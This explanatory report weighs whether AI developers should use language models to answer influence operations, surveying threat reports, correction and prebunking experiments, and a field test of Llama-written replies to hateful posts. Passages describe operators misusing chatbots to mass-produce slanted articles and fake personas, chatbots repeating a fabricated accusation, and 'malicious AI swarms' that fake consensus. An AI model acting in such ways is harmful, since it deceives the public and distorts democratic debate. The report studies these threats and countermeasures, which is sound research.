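# Should AI developers deploy models as automated counterspeech against influence operations?

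## What automated counterspeech is and what it would answer

Counterspeech is answering false or harmful speech with more speech. Traditionally, people do this themselves, replying to claims they think are wrong instead of asking a platform to remove them. In automated counterspeech, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes the reply, and a human may or may not approve it before it appears. The proposal is that AI developers should use their own models this way against influence operations, which are coordinated efforts, often by a state and often under false identities, to shape what a public believes or does.

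Automated counterspeech already exists in part. On X, formerly Twitter, programs draft Community Notes, the short texts that appear under misleading posts, and users ask the chatbot Grok to check other people's posts. Meanwhile, professional fact-checking has declined. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its partnership with independent fact-checkers in the United States and move to user-written notes like X's.

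Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread knowing it is false or misleading. A correction, or debunking, refutes a claim after people have seen it. Prebunking, or inoculation, warns people about a claim or manipulation technique and refutes it before they see it.

Influence operations and misinformation overlap less than everyday usage suggests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as one whose operators hide their identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a broader definition that also emphasizes concealed origin, sponsorship and coordination. Neither definition requires the operators to post anything false, which greatly affects what a factual reply can do.

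### Five forms of deployment

A developer could put a model to this work in at least five ways, which run here from the least to the most intrusive.

| Form | Who starts the exchange | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers inside the developer's own chatbot | The user, by asking | Nobody; the developer shapes the model's behaviour in advance |
| Public reply on a platform when tagged | A user who tags the chatbot under a post | Nobody before it appears |
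| Drafted notes on posts | The program, or users who request a note | Human raters, before the public sees the note |
| Prebunking messages | The organisation that runs the campaign | That organisation, if the wording is fixed; nobody, if the model writes afresh for each recipient |
| Unasked replies from automated accounts | The program | Usually nobody; an operator sets the rules |

These forms are ordered by how far the text reaches beyond the people who asked for it. Only the person who asked the question reads a chatbot's answer. A tagged reply reaches everyone in the thread, including whoever wrote the disputed post, who may not welcome it. Prebunking goes to people who did not ask for it and may not have seen the disputed content. An unrequested reply publicly singles out one speaker. The degree of human control does not follow the same order. A note that strangers must rate before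 it appears gets a stricter check than a tagged reply, although many more people see it.

A developer can run the first form without a partner. The others generally need a platform to carry the messages, so the decision to deploy is seldom the developer's alone.

### How an influence operation works

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran one of the nine operations that Anthropic describes, and the case has most of the usual features. The agency set up about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and used more than 250 other X accounts to comment on the articles and share them. Its software had Claude rewrite genuine news stories with a political slant, and the sites published the results under the names of invented journalists. The agency produced at least 8,913 articles this way in about 20 languages, and the slant depended on the customer. On 11 September 2025,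 several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

An influence operation uses accounts, content and amplification. The accounts need careful preparation. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia put about a thousand fake X accounts through a warm-up period so that they would look as if real people had been using them. Amplification can be crude. The same company's dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister.

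The remaining part is laundering, which means passing a claim through other outlets until its origin is hidden. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write stories that a series of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated, so that each seemed to confirm the others. Laundering works best when a real person or organisation ends up sharing the claim. In *Noise Without Effect*, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) tracked attacks on Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, before the parliamentary election of June 2026. They found 56 fake news sites aimed at Armenians and run by Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for staged whistleblower videos. One video with the hallmarks of the group's work accused Pashinyan of selling Armenian television to a Turkish company. It spread from X to the Instagram account of GlobalHye, an Armenian diaspora group in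 the United States, so GlobalHye's followers received it from an organisation they knew.

A factual reply can address an influence operation's content if that content makes a checkable claim. Storm-1516 has made many such claims, including that Pashinyan stole money for his campaign and that France was sending the Foreign Legion to Armenia ten days before the vote.

Other operations offer much less to correct. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website credited to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it by serious academic presses. A fact-checker who tested one of them sentence by sentence might well have found nothing wrong. The fraud lay in the false bylines, the hidden operators, and the institute's own "sovereignty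 index", which rated Russia favorably. The dispute over that index is more about weighting than about fact.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a still harder case. Accounts that probably originated in China posted comments and images claiming that data centres were raising electricity prices for ordinary families. Some posed as Americans, and according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators invented both US-based and Chinese immigrant personas. Many real Americans hold the same view. A model that replied with figures would have taken a side in a legitimate debate without addressing the impersonation.

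Some tactics contain no claim to rebut. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a programme of "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its methods included filing mass complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and impersonating US officials to frighten critics.

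The useful reply to this sort of deception would name the operator. That takes login records, evidence of shared hosting and matching account histories, which platforms and developers have but a model reading a thread does not. Behaviour is also a better sign of an operation than wording. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (Ferrara, 2026) compared the archives of seven state campaigns, 25 million tweets in all, with ordinary users where a matched sample existed. The state accounts had moved away from the "troll" language of 2016 but still coordinated between 7 and 70 times more tightly than real people did.

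### How far operations reach, and what they change

The most careful measurement concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 presidential campaign. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 US Twitter users to the posts in their timelines, to compare each person's change of opinion with what that person might have seen.

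By the study's rough estimate, 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds over eight months. Exposure was very uneven, with 1% of respondents accounting for 70% of exposures and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline held about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts as Democrats or independents, so the material went largely to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

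The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in positions on eight policy issues, perceived polarization or voting. Weak data can also produce a null result, so they tested how large a relationship they could rule out. For 17 of 18 issue and polarization outcomes, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations. The simulated change in the vote for Trump was -0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from -1.15 to 0.78.

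This is good evidence that one campaign on one platform had little effect on the people it reached, but weaker evidence about influence operations in general. The data are observational, and about 150 respondents accounted for 98% of the exposures, so Eady and colleagues warn that the relationship could have been different if other users had seen the posts. They did not examine other platforms or other forms of interference, such as hacking.

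An experiment on TikTok videos gives a reason not to generalise. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a working copy of the app and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes, with real videos assigned at random. Videos by pro-China influencers made viewers more favourable to China and to its economy and political system, while Chinese state media had the opposite effect. Random assignment makes the causal claim much firmer than in the Twitter study, but participants answered the questions straight after viewing, and even these influencers appear fairly rarely in real TikTok feeds. The most effective videos generally focused on how advanced the Chinese economy is. Many of their makers may be motivated by advertising money, and such videos contain little that could be corrected.

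NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, counted 97 million views for 12 Storm-1516 claims in the first half of 2025. Such counts deserve some suspicion because they don't measure whether viewers changed their minds. Researchers at CREST, a British centre for the study of security threats, also point out that nobody knows how far automated accounts inflate them.

Developers grade reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, a single community on a single platform, up to Category Six. Anthropic put the LKM and Malaysian operations in Category Two, with no sign that they had spread beyond their own networks. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a local FM station broadcast its material daily. Most of the content Anthropic's investigators found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest audiences came through state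 media. These cases are a skewed sample because they include only operations that a developer caught, some of them before launch. The developer also cannot track the content once it leaves the chatbot.

When an influence operation reaches a large audience, it usually does so through other people's accounts. Ferrara found that the state campaigns' own accounts supplied between 0.10% and 5.31% of the reach of their most successful posts. In 2016, Twitter users likewise saw the Russian posts mostly through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed. OpenAI reports that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This suggests that counterspeech replies to an operation's own accounts will mostly reach other fake accounts. The replies worth writing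 are to real people who have repeated the claim, though those people are not running an influence operation.

AI could remove the limits that human labour places on influence operations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue common goals while varying their tone, adapt to responses as they come, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Their main worry is manufactured consensus. People adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, and a thousand varied personas can fake widespread agreement in a way that a thousand identical posts cannot. They present these harms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which uses Mali and Ethiopia as case studies, treats swarming as a matter of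 degree that researchers have yet to measure.

There is little direct evidence. *IO Factory* (2026) simulated 1,000 AI operators among 10,000 civilians. About a third of the exposures it evaluated for one target attitude, trust in Russia, changed that attitude. But the civilians were also software, so the figure describes only the simulation. The closest real case in Anthropic's report is a man in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a script called "fake_news_3.py", which produced invented Bengali news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) recorded no breakthrough capabilities among influence operators.

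### What developers do now

Developers currently respond to influence operations by trying to cut off their supply of content. OpenAI and Anthropic ban the accounts involved, share indicators (the domain names, account handles and hosting details that let others recognise the same network) and publish reports. Anthropic also builds detectors from each case. Google says it uses classifiers, builds protections into its Gemini model and disables malicious accounts. Publishing reports is the closest of these measures to counterspeech, but the people who read threat reports are rarely the people who saw the posts.

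This work has one advantage over action on a social platform, because a developer can catch an operation while its operators are still planning it. But it doesn't always stop the operation. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a Google study of pro-Russian influence networks, describes operators who replace blocked domains and carry on after exposure, sometimes mocking the people who exposed them.

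### The case for going further, and the case against

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516. Jessica Brandt recounts the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it.

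The argument for going further is that the ban came after the audience had gathered, and human fact-checkers, who are fewer in number, seldom work fast enough to respond sooner. Developers also can't avoid involvement, because people already ask their models about such claims and get answers one way or the other. A model can reply at any hour and in languages that few fact-checkers cover. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI agents under strict governance could spread accurate information and warn targeted communities, both before and after a campaign takes hold.

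Much of the argument against automated counterspeech comes from the same morning in Texas. Brandt's explanation is a data void, a gap in which no authoritative report exists yet and only the fabricated one can be found. Speed matters most in those hours, when a model also has the least to check against. A chatbot that makes an error in private misleads the person who asked, but the same error in unsolicited replies would have spread the accusation to people who had never heard it.

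Schroeder and colleagues themselves call defensive agents "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", chiefly because a government could use them to suppress dissent. They would permit such agents only with independent oversight, public criteria and clear labels, and only where someone has verified the manipulation. Otherwise, the defenders' output could crowd out human speech. They also doubt that a contest between swarms would be even, since the honest side cannot impersonate people or play on their fears. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that over time, people who leave judgement to poorly aligned systems may lose the ability to judge for themselves, and shared knowledge may drift without anyone checking it.

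Automated counterspeech would also rely on the judgement of the developer, which may have a stake in the dispute. OpenAI has a large commercial interest in new data centres, and in its report on the Chinese accounts it describes them as a foundation of American technological leadership. If ChatGPT had replied to those posts about electricity bills, it would have been arguing its owner's case, and some of the people it argued with would have been real.

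## Experiments on corrections written by people

Judging whether automated counterspeech works requires knowing how well corrections work when people write them. Researchers have measured this in many online surveys and a few experiments on live platforms. Corrections usually lower belief in the claim they address, but often only slightly, and they affect attitudes and votes much less.

### How a correction experiment works

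In the standard experiment, participants read a false claim, often laid out as a social media post, and a randomly chosen subset also reads a correction. Everyone then rates how accurate the claim is, usually on a four- or five-point scale, and the difference between the two groups' average ratings measures the effect of the correction. Careful researchers also include true claims, because otherwise a correction that made people doubt everything would count as a success. Some researchers question participants again days or weeks later to see how much of the effect is left.

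Taking part in these experiments is unlike scrolling through a feed. Participants are shown the correction whether they want it or not, while few people look for fact-checks on their own, as Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) point out in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. Asking participants about accuracy also makes them think about it, which people seldom do while scrolling. Answers about sharing are hypothetical, and most users avoid sharing political news anyway. Participants also tend to see a claim once, whereas an influence operation would repeat it from many accounts. Most of these differences probably make corrections seem more effective than they would be in real use.

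### How much a short correction changes

Altay and colleagues ran an experiment in March 2021 with 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants rated nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some saw only the posts, while others also saw a short user comment refuting each of four false posts. For half of those who saw comments, each comment also linked to a fact-check from a news organisation such as the BBC.

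The comments lowered belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale. Only two of the twelve comparisons with uncorrected posts (three countries, two kinds of comment, two outcomes) were statistically significant, both in India for comments with a link. British participants already believed so little of the misinformation that corrections could hardly lower their belief further.

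Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *The Power of the Crowd*. They tested how comments affected the way 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany responded to posts on subjects including vaccines, climate change and 5G. Corrective comments reduced the perceived accuracy of false posts, and people's intention to like or share them, in 25 of 29 tests.

The two sets of results are closer than they look. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* (2024), an earlier article on the same experiments, puts the effect of one corrective comment with few likes in the UK at 0.10 points on a four-point scale, or about 3% of the distance from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". Altay and colleagues measured about the same effect in Brazil. The results differ largely in statistical power, because Stöckel's team had about twice as many participants per country and each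 participant could see some posts with corrections and others without.

However, these corrections gave very little detail. One of the British comments read only "Well, this is a blatant lie". Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, distinguish rebuttals by ordinary users from debunking, which gives a detailed factual explanation. Altay and colleagues consider professional fact-checks effective. A language model can write a detailed explanation as quickly as a person can write a short comment, so results from short user comments may understate how well a model's corrections would work.

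In the same experiments, Stöckel and colleagues also placed false refutations, which they call miscorrections, under true news. All but one version made people think the true posts were less accurate. In Germany this happened even when the post carried the logo of the news outlet it came from. The researchers suggest that readers don't weigh the comment carefully and are swayed by it partly because they read it last. If so, a model's mistaken corrections would persuade people too. Far more of the news on social media is true than false, so a system that replied to every doubtful-looking post would have many chances to make such mistakes.

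### Backfire, continued influence and decay

For years, the main worry about corrections was the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to weaken. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) traces the idea to Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who reported in 2010 that corrections sometimes increased misperceptions among people whose ideology fit the false claim. Later studies have mostly failed to find this effect. In the experiments by Stöckel and colleagues, corrections worked about equally well whether or not a false post matched the reader's views.

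In another version of the theory, corrections can backfire because they usually have to repeat the false claim. People tend to believe what sounds familiar, so the repetition might do more harm than the refutation does good. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), the only clear demonstration of this was in an unpublished manuscript about a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside facts. After half an hour, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried to reproduce a published 2017 vaccine experiment that had also found a backfire, but could not.

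A public reply can also reach people who have never heard the claim, and might lead some of them to believe it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving people a correction without the original misinformation, and found no reliable backfire effect. The risk of spreading a falsehood by denying it is therefore a weak reason against automated counterspeech, at least when the denial is accurate.

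A better-supported problem is the continued influence effect. As Ecker and colleagues describe it, people often keep relying on a false claim in their reasoning after a correction. In a classic experiment, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report blames paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one says that the cupboard was empty. When the experimenters ask why there was so much smoke, many participants still mention the paint. They do so less if the correction offers another cause, such as arson, because a retraction alone leaves the fire unexplained and people fall back on the only explanation they have.

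This suggests that a good reply to a fabricated story should explain what did happen, or at least where the story came from. That is harder than saying the story is false, and in the first hours after a fabricated video appears, nobody may know enough to do it.

The effects of corrections also wear off. John Carey and colleagues studied fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, and called the effects "ephemeral" in the title of their 2022 article. A program could repeat a correction cheaply, though people might tire of it.

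Even while a correction lasts, it may change little beyond the belief it corrects. In experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nyhan and colleagues corrected claims made by Donald Trump. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change. Altay and colleagues think it far from certain that correcting beliefs changes attitudes or behaviour. Influence operations face much the same obstacle, which may be one reason Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between Russian posts and voting in 2016. Automated counterspeech could therefore correct beliefs without making a visible difference to an election.

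### Field experiments on replies to hate speech

Survey participants are mostly bystanders who read a correction of someone else's post. Evidence on how the poster reacts comes mainly from research on hate speech, where several teams have replied to real users and then tracked those users' behavior. These studies are only loosely comparable to corrections of misinformation, because a slur makes no factual claim to refute, so the replies appeal to decency or to the consequences.

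Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, studied 242 white men on Twitter who had directed a racial slur at another user, and replied to 191 of them. The replies came from accounts Munger controlled and reminded the men that such language hurts real people. Munger varied the apparent sender, who had a cartoon picture of either a white or a black man and either almost no followers or about 500 that Munger had bought.

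Only the replies from white men with many followers reduced use of the slur. Men who got one of these replies used it 0.26 fewer times a day over the first week than men who got no reply. The difference shrank to 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and it was no longer significant after two months. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Among men who showed their real name or face, a reply from a black man with few followers was followed by more slurs, although that result comes from an even smaller group.

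In an experiment published in 2021, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues tested three kinds of message on 1,350 Twitter users. Messages that encouraged empathy with the people under attack led more users to delete their posts, and users wrote fewer hateful posts over the next four weeks. The Immigration Policy Lab reports in *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* that these hateful posts fell by around one-third. Humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

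Several of the same researchers later tested replies to 2,102 xenophobic tweets in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). The replies asked users to imagine the target's experience, asked them to recall being attacked online themselves, or shared a minority member's story. Together, these replies raised the share of users who deleted the tweet from 5.1% to 8.7%. Simple disapproval had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The tweets also got about half as many likes, partly because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having none.

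The messages did not significantly change what people posted over the following month. The senders of the tweets wrote 418 replies, of which 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had sent the counterspeech. An automated replier would likely draw many such hostile replies and few apologies, even if its messages do some good among onlookers.

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Fraiberger, 2026) describes a much larger trial that used videos instead of direct replies. For 20 weeks, the campaign aimed videos by Nigerian celebrities at 73,136 X users who had engaged with ethnic hate. Hate content fell by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about three quarters of the reduction persisted for another four months. The change per person was small, but it lasted better than the effect Munger found, perhaps because people saw the messages repeatedly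 and from celebrities they already knew.

### When a language model wrote the reply

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports the first field test of replies written by a language model, run in the summer of 2024. The researchers randomly divided 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content into five groups. One group got no reply. Two got stock messages, one appealing to empathy and the other warning of the consequences of hateful posts, such as damage to one's reputation. The last two groups got an appeal or a warning that Llama 3, a model from Meta, had tailored to the post. People ran the accounts that sent the replies, and the researchers followed each user for two weeks.

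| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts over the next two weeks | Rise in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | 3.44% |
| Stock appeal to empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | 2.99% |
| Stock warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | 1.88% |
| Model-written appeal to empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | 9.74% |
| Model-written warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | 4.54% |

The stock warning was the only reply that significantly reduced the number of hateful posts, by 1.03 per user. Users who got the model's warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the stock warning, after the researchers adjusted for users' earlier behaviour. Users also used more toxic language after the model's appeals to empathy than after the stock appeals.

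This is fair evidence that tailoring the reply didn't help, but weak evidence that it did harm. Neither kind of model-written reply had a significantly different effect on hateful posts or toxicity than no reply. The differences from the stock messages only just reached significance, in an experiment with many comparisons. Users who got the model's appeal to empathy were less likely than the control group to delete their posts, but the stock appeal had almost the same effect, so the cause may have been the appeal to empathy rather than the tailoring.

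The results also conflict with those of Hangartner's team, which had found that empathy worked and warnings did not. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile in the meantime. They also suspect that users recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them, but they did not test this.

Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, and no field replication with a newer one seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), measured opinions instead of behaviour. It tested 36 ways of adapting Llama 2, an even older model, to write replies for political forums on Reddit. Crowd workers found the replies more persuasive when the model had seen the preceding conversation and some of the user's past comments. Several other ways of tailoring the replies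 made them worse. But crowd workers judging a reply to a stranger may react differently from the person who receives it.

### What makes a correction work

In both sets of survey experiments, linking to evidence added little to the effect of a correction. Extra likes and additional corrective comments didn't significantly increase the effect either. Participants in the experiment by Altay and colleagues could not open the links, which may have hidden some of their value. Stöckel and colleagues add that on a real platform, likes and links can help a comment rise to the top of a thread, where more people will see it.

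Speed probably matters for the same reason. These surveys can't measure the effect of delay because they show the correction directly below the claim. On a real platform, a reply that arrives a day late misses everyone who saw the claim and moved on, as it would have with the false video about James Talarico. A model's clearest advantage over human fact-checkers is that it can reply sooner.

The best evidence on tone is correlational. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2025) covers more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years. Hate was lowest after plain opinions without insults, even when they contained no facts. Sarcasm was sometimes followed by less hate too, especially where organised extremist groups were present. The researchers matched similar exchanges to make the comparison fairer, but civil replies may still be more common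 in threads that were going to stay civil anyway.

How much the speaker matters depends on the purpose of the reply. Altay and colleagues note that corrections from experts look more effective in comparisons across studies, but that most of this advantage disappears when a single experiment varies the source. In one such test, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. The effect of an appeal to behave better seems to depend much more on who makes it, judging by Munger's small experiment. A model that discloses that it is a model cannot claim to belong to the group it is addressing, so it is probably more likely to correct a factual error than to shame someone out of spreading it.

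## Experiments on prebunking, by people and by AI

Prebunking warns people about a false claim before they encounter it, whereas a correction comes afterwards. A language model seems well suited to prebunking because it can write a warning about a predictable rumour in seconds. In experiments, such warnings usually lower belief in false claims, including when a model writes them. Researchers still disagree about how much of this effect comes from better judgement and how much from a general rise in suspicion.

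### Inoculation theory

Prebunking grew out of inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation against Misinformation*, trace it to the idea of a "vaccine for brainwash". According to Tech4Humanity Lab (2025), a research group at Virginia Tech, McGuire's early work dealt with "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people have hardly ever had to defend them.

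An inoculating message warns readers that somebody may try to mislead them, presents the misleading argument in a weakened form, and refutes it. This should make them harder to persuade with the full version, just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off the real one later. In an experiment described in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, and gave them facts to rebut the misinformation before showing it to them. This partly protected them against the misinformation.

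A claim prebunk refutes one falsehood in advance, such as the rumour that dead people's votes swing elections. A technique prebunk teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation, whatever the subject. The best-known technique prebunk is the browser game Bad News, which covers six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonation through fake accounts, conspiracy theories and trolling.

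Prebunks that warn people about manipulation techniques don't require anyone to predict the next false claim. Their weakness is that honest people use some of the same techniques. For example, a charity's appeal can be emotional and accurate, but someone who has learned to distrust emotional language may distrust it anyway.

Prebunks of specific claims may also protect against arguments they don't mention. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites evidence that people resist an attack about equally well whether the earlier message refuted the attack's argument or a different one.

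### Better judgement or more doubt

The table shows invented results for an experiment in which people accepted or rejected each of a set of headlines, half of them true. One group received no prebunk, and the other two each received a different one.

| Group | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prebunk | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | -0.5 |
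| Prebunk A | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Prebunk B | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | -0.25 |

Both prebunks were equally successful at getting people to reject false headlines, but prebunk A also led people to reject many true headlines that they would otherwise have accepted. It made them more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false. A researcher who looked only at the false headlines would miss this difference.

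The last two columns come from signal detection theory. If H is the share of true headlines accepted and F the share of false ones, discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 31% becomes about -0.5, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 84% becomes about 1. Prebunk A lowers both z-scores by half a point, so d′ stays at 1. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is higher when people need more convincing to accept any headline, true or false. Discernment is the more common word for discrimination, although many researchers measure it instead by subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones.

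More doubt would be a poor result because people already tend toward doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People told true news from false fairly well, and when they made mistakes, they were more likely to reject true news than to accept false news.

Many prebunking studies were not designed to detect this problem. Of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people told it apart from real information. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, and both of its main outcomes concern only misleading content.

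Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. They measured discrimination as the chance that a player rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, where 50% is guesswork. In one experiment, discrimination rose from 75% before the game to 78% after it, which was not a statistically significant difference, but players clearly became more doubtful of headlines in general. With an easier set of headlines, neither discrimination nor general doubt changed much. Across the five studies, where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players doubt both kinds more and did not improve discrimination.

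However, the original studies used very few true headlines. That experiment had two out of eight, and another had three out of 21. This undermines the early claims that the games worked, but it also makes the reanalysis a weak test of whether players improved.

Critics of prebunking also often cite *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), which tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most of these interventions lowered belief in both false and true claims in the United States and Poland, but the effects in Hong Kong were not significant. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, all the effects had disappeared a week later. The experiment shows that well-meant warnings can increase doubt, but it did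 not test inoculation. Hoes and colleagues later added funding from Meta to their declaration of competing interests.

Proponents of inoculation theory replied in October 2025 with *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. The team included Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, two of the theory's leading advocates. Both games and videos helped participants tell reliable from unreliable information and did not make them more sceptical overall.

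Another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation made people stricter about what they accepted as true without making them better at telling true from false. However, most participants were in control groups or received other interventions, such as media literacy training. Only 2,711 received inoculation alone, and another 1,466 received it with feedback on their answers.

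Simchon and colleagues therefore have much more data on inoculation itself. The best reason for caution, which Stafford gives in *Helping people spot misinformation*, is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If the group's false headlines contained unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, participants could have learned to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and pooling the experiments would not remove the flaw.

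Other results suggest a modest benefit. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action, without making them doubt true statements more. In 2024, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when they also reminded people to think about accuracy. Technique prebunking probably helps a little in tests, but its effect depends on the wording.

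### Videos on YouTube, and how fast protection fades

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, moved prebunking from games to short videos, which people can watch without having to choose to play a game. Their five videos explained manipulation techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. After six randomised studies with 6,464 participants, they ran a field experiment on YouTube. Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) report in *Network Prebunking Problem* that the YouTube viewers became better at recognising the techniques.

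The YouTube experiment shows that prebunking can reach people during ordinary viewing. But recognising a technique is easier than judging whether a claim is true, and someone who learns to notice emotional language could then distrust accurate reports that contain it. One of the researchers worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Because Google owns YouTube, it is one of the few AI developers that could run such a campaign on its own platform.

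Maertens and colleagues (2021) tested how long protection lasts. Participants played either Bad News or Tetris and then rated headlines. In the first experiment, the researchers tested them immediately and again after one, five and 13 weeks, and the Bad News players still gave false headlines lower ratings at the end. In the second, the researchers did not test participants between the first day and the ninth week, and by then the effect was negligible. The repeated tests in the first experiment had probably acted as boosters.

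When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed these data, they found no improvement in discrimination at any point. The players did become stricter, and this lasted 13 weeks. Only 58 Bad News players in the first experiment and 54 in the second completed every test, so the timing is very approximate. It still suggests that a developer would need to repeat a prebunk or deliver it shortly before people encounter the false claim. The effects of corrections also fade, but people receive a correction when they need it.

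### Election rumours and AI-written warnings

The most thorough tests of AI-written prebunking took place around the 2024 US presidential election. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, which involved 4,293 registered voters and five rumours, including claims about hacking and rigged voting machines. A language model wrote a prebunking article for each rumour. Participants read either that article or an unrelated one about returning to the office, and then a human-written article promoting the rumour.

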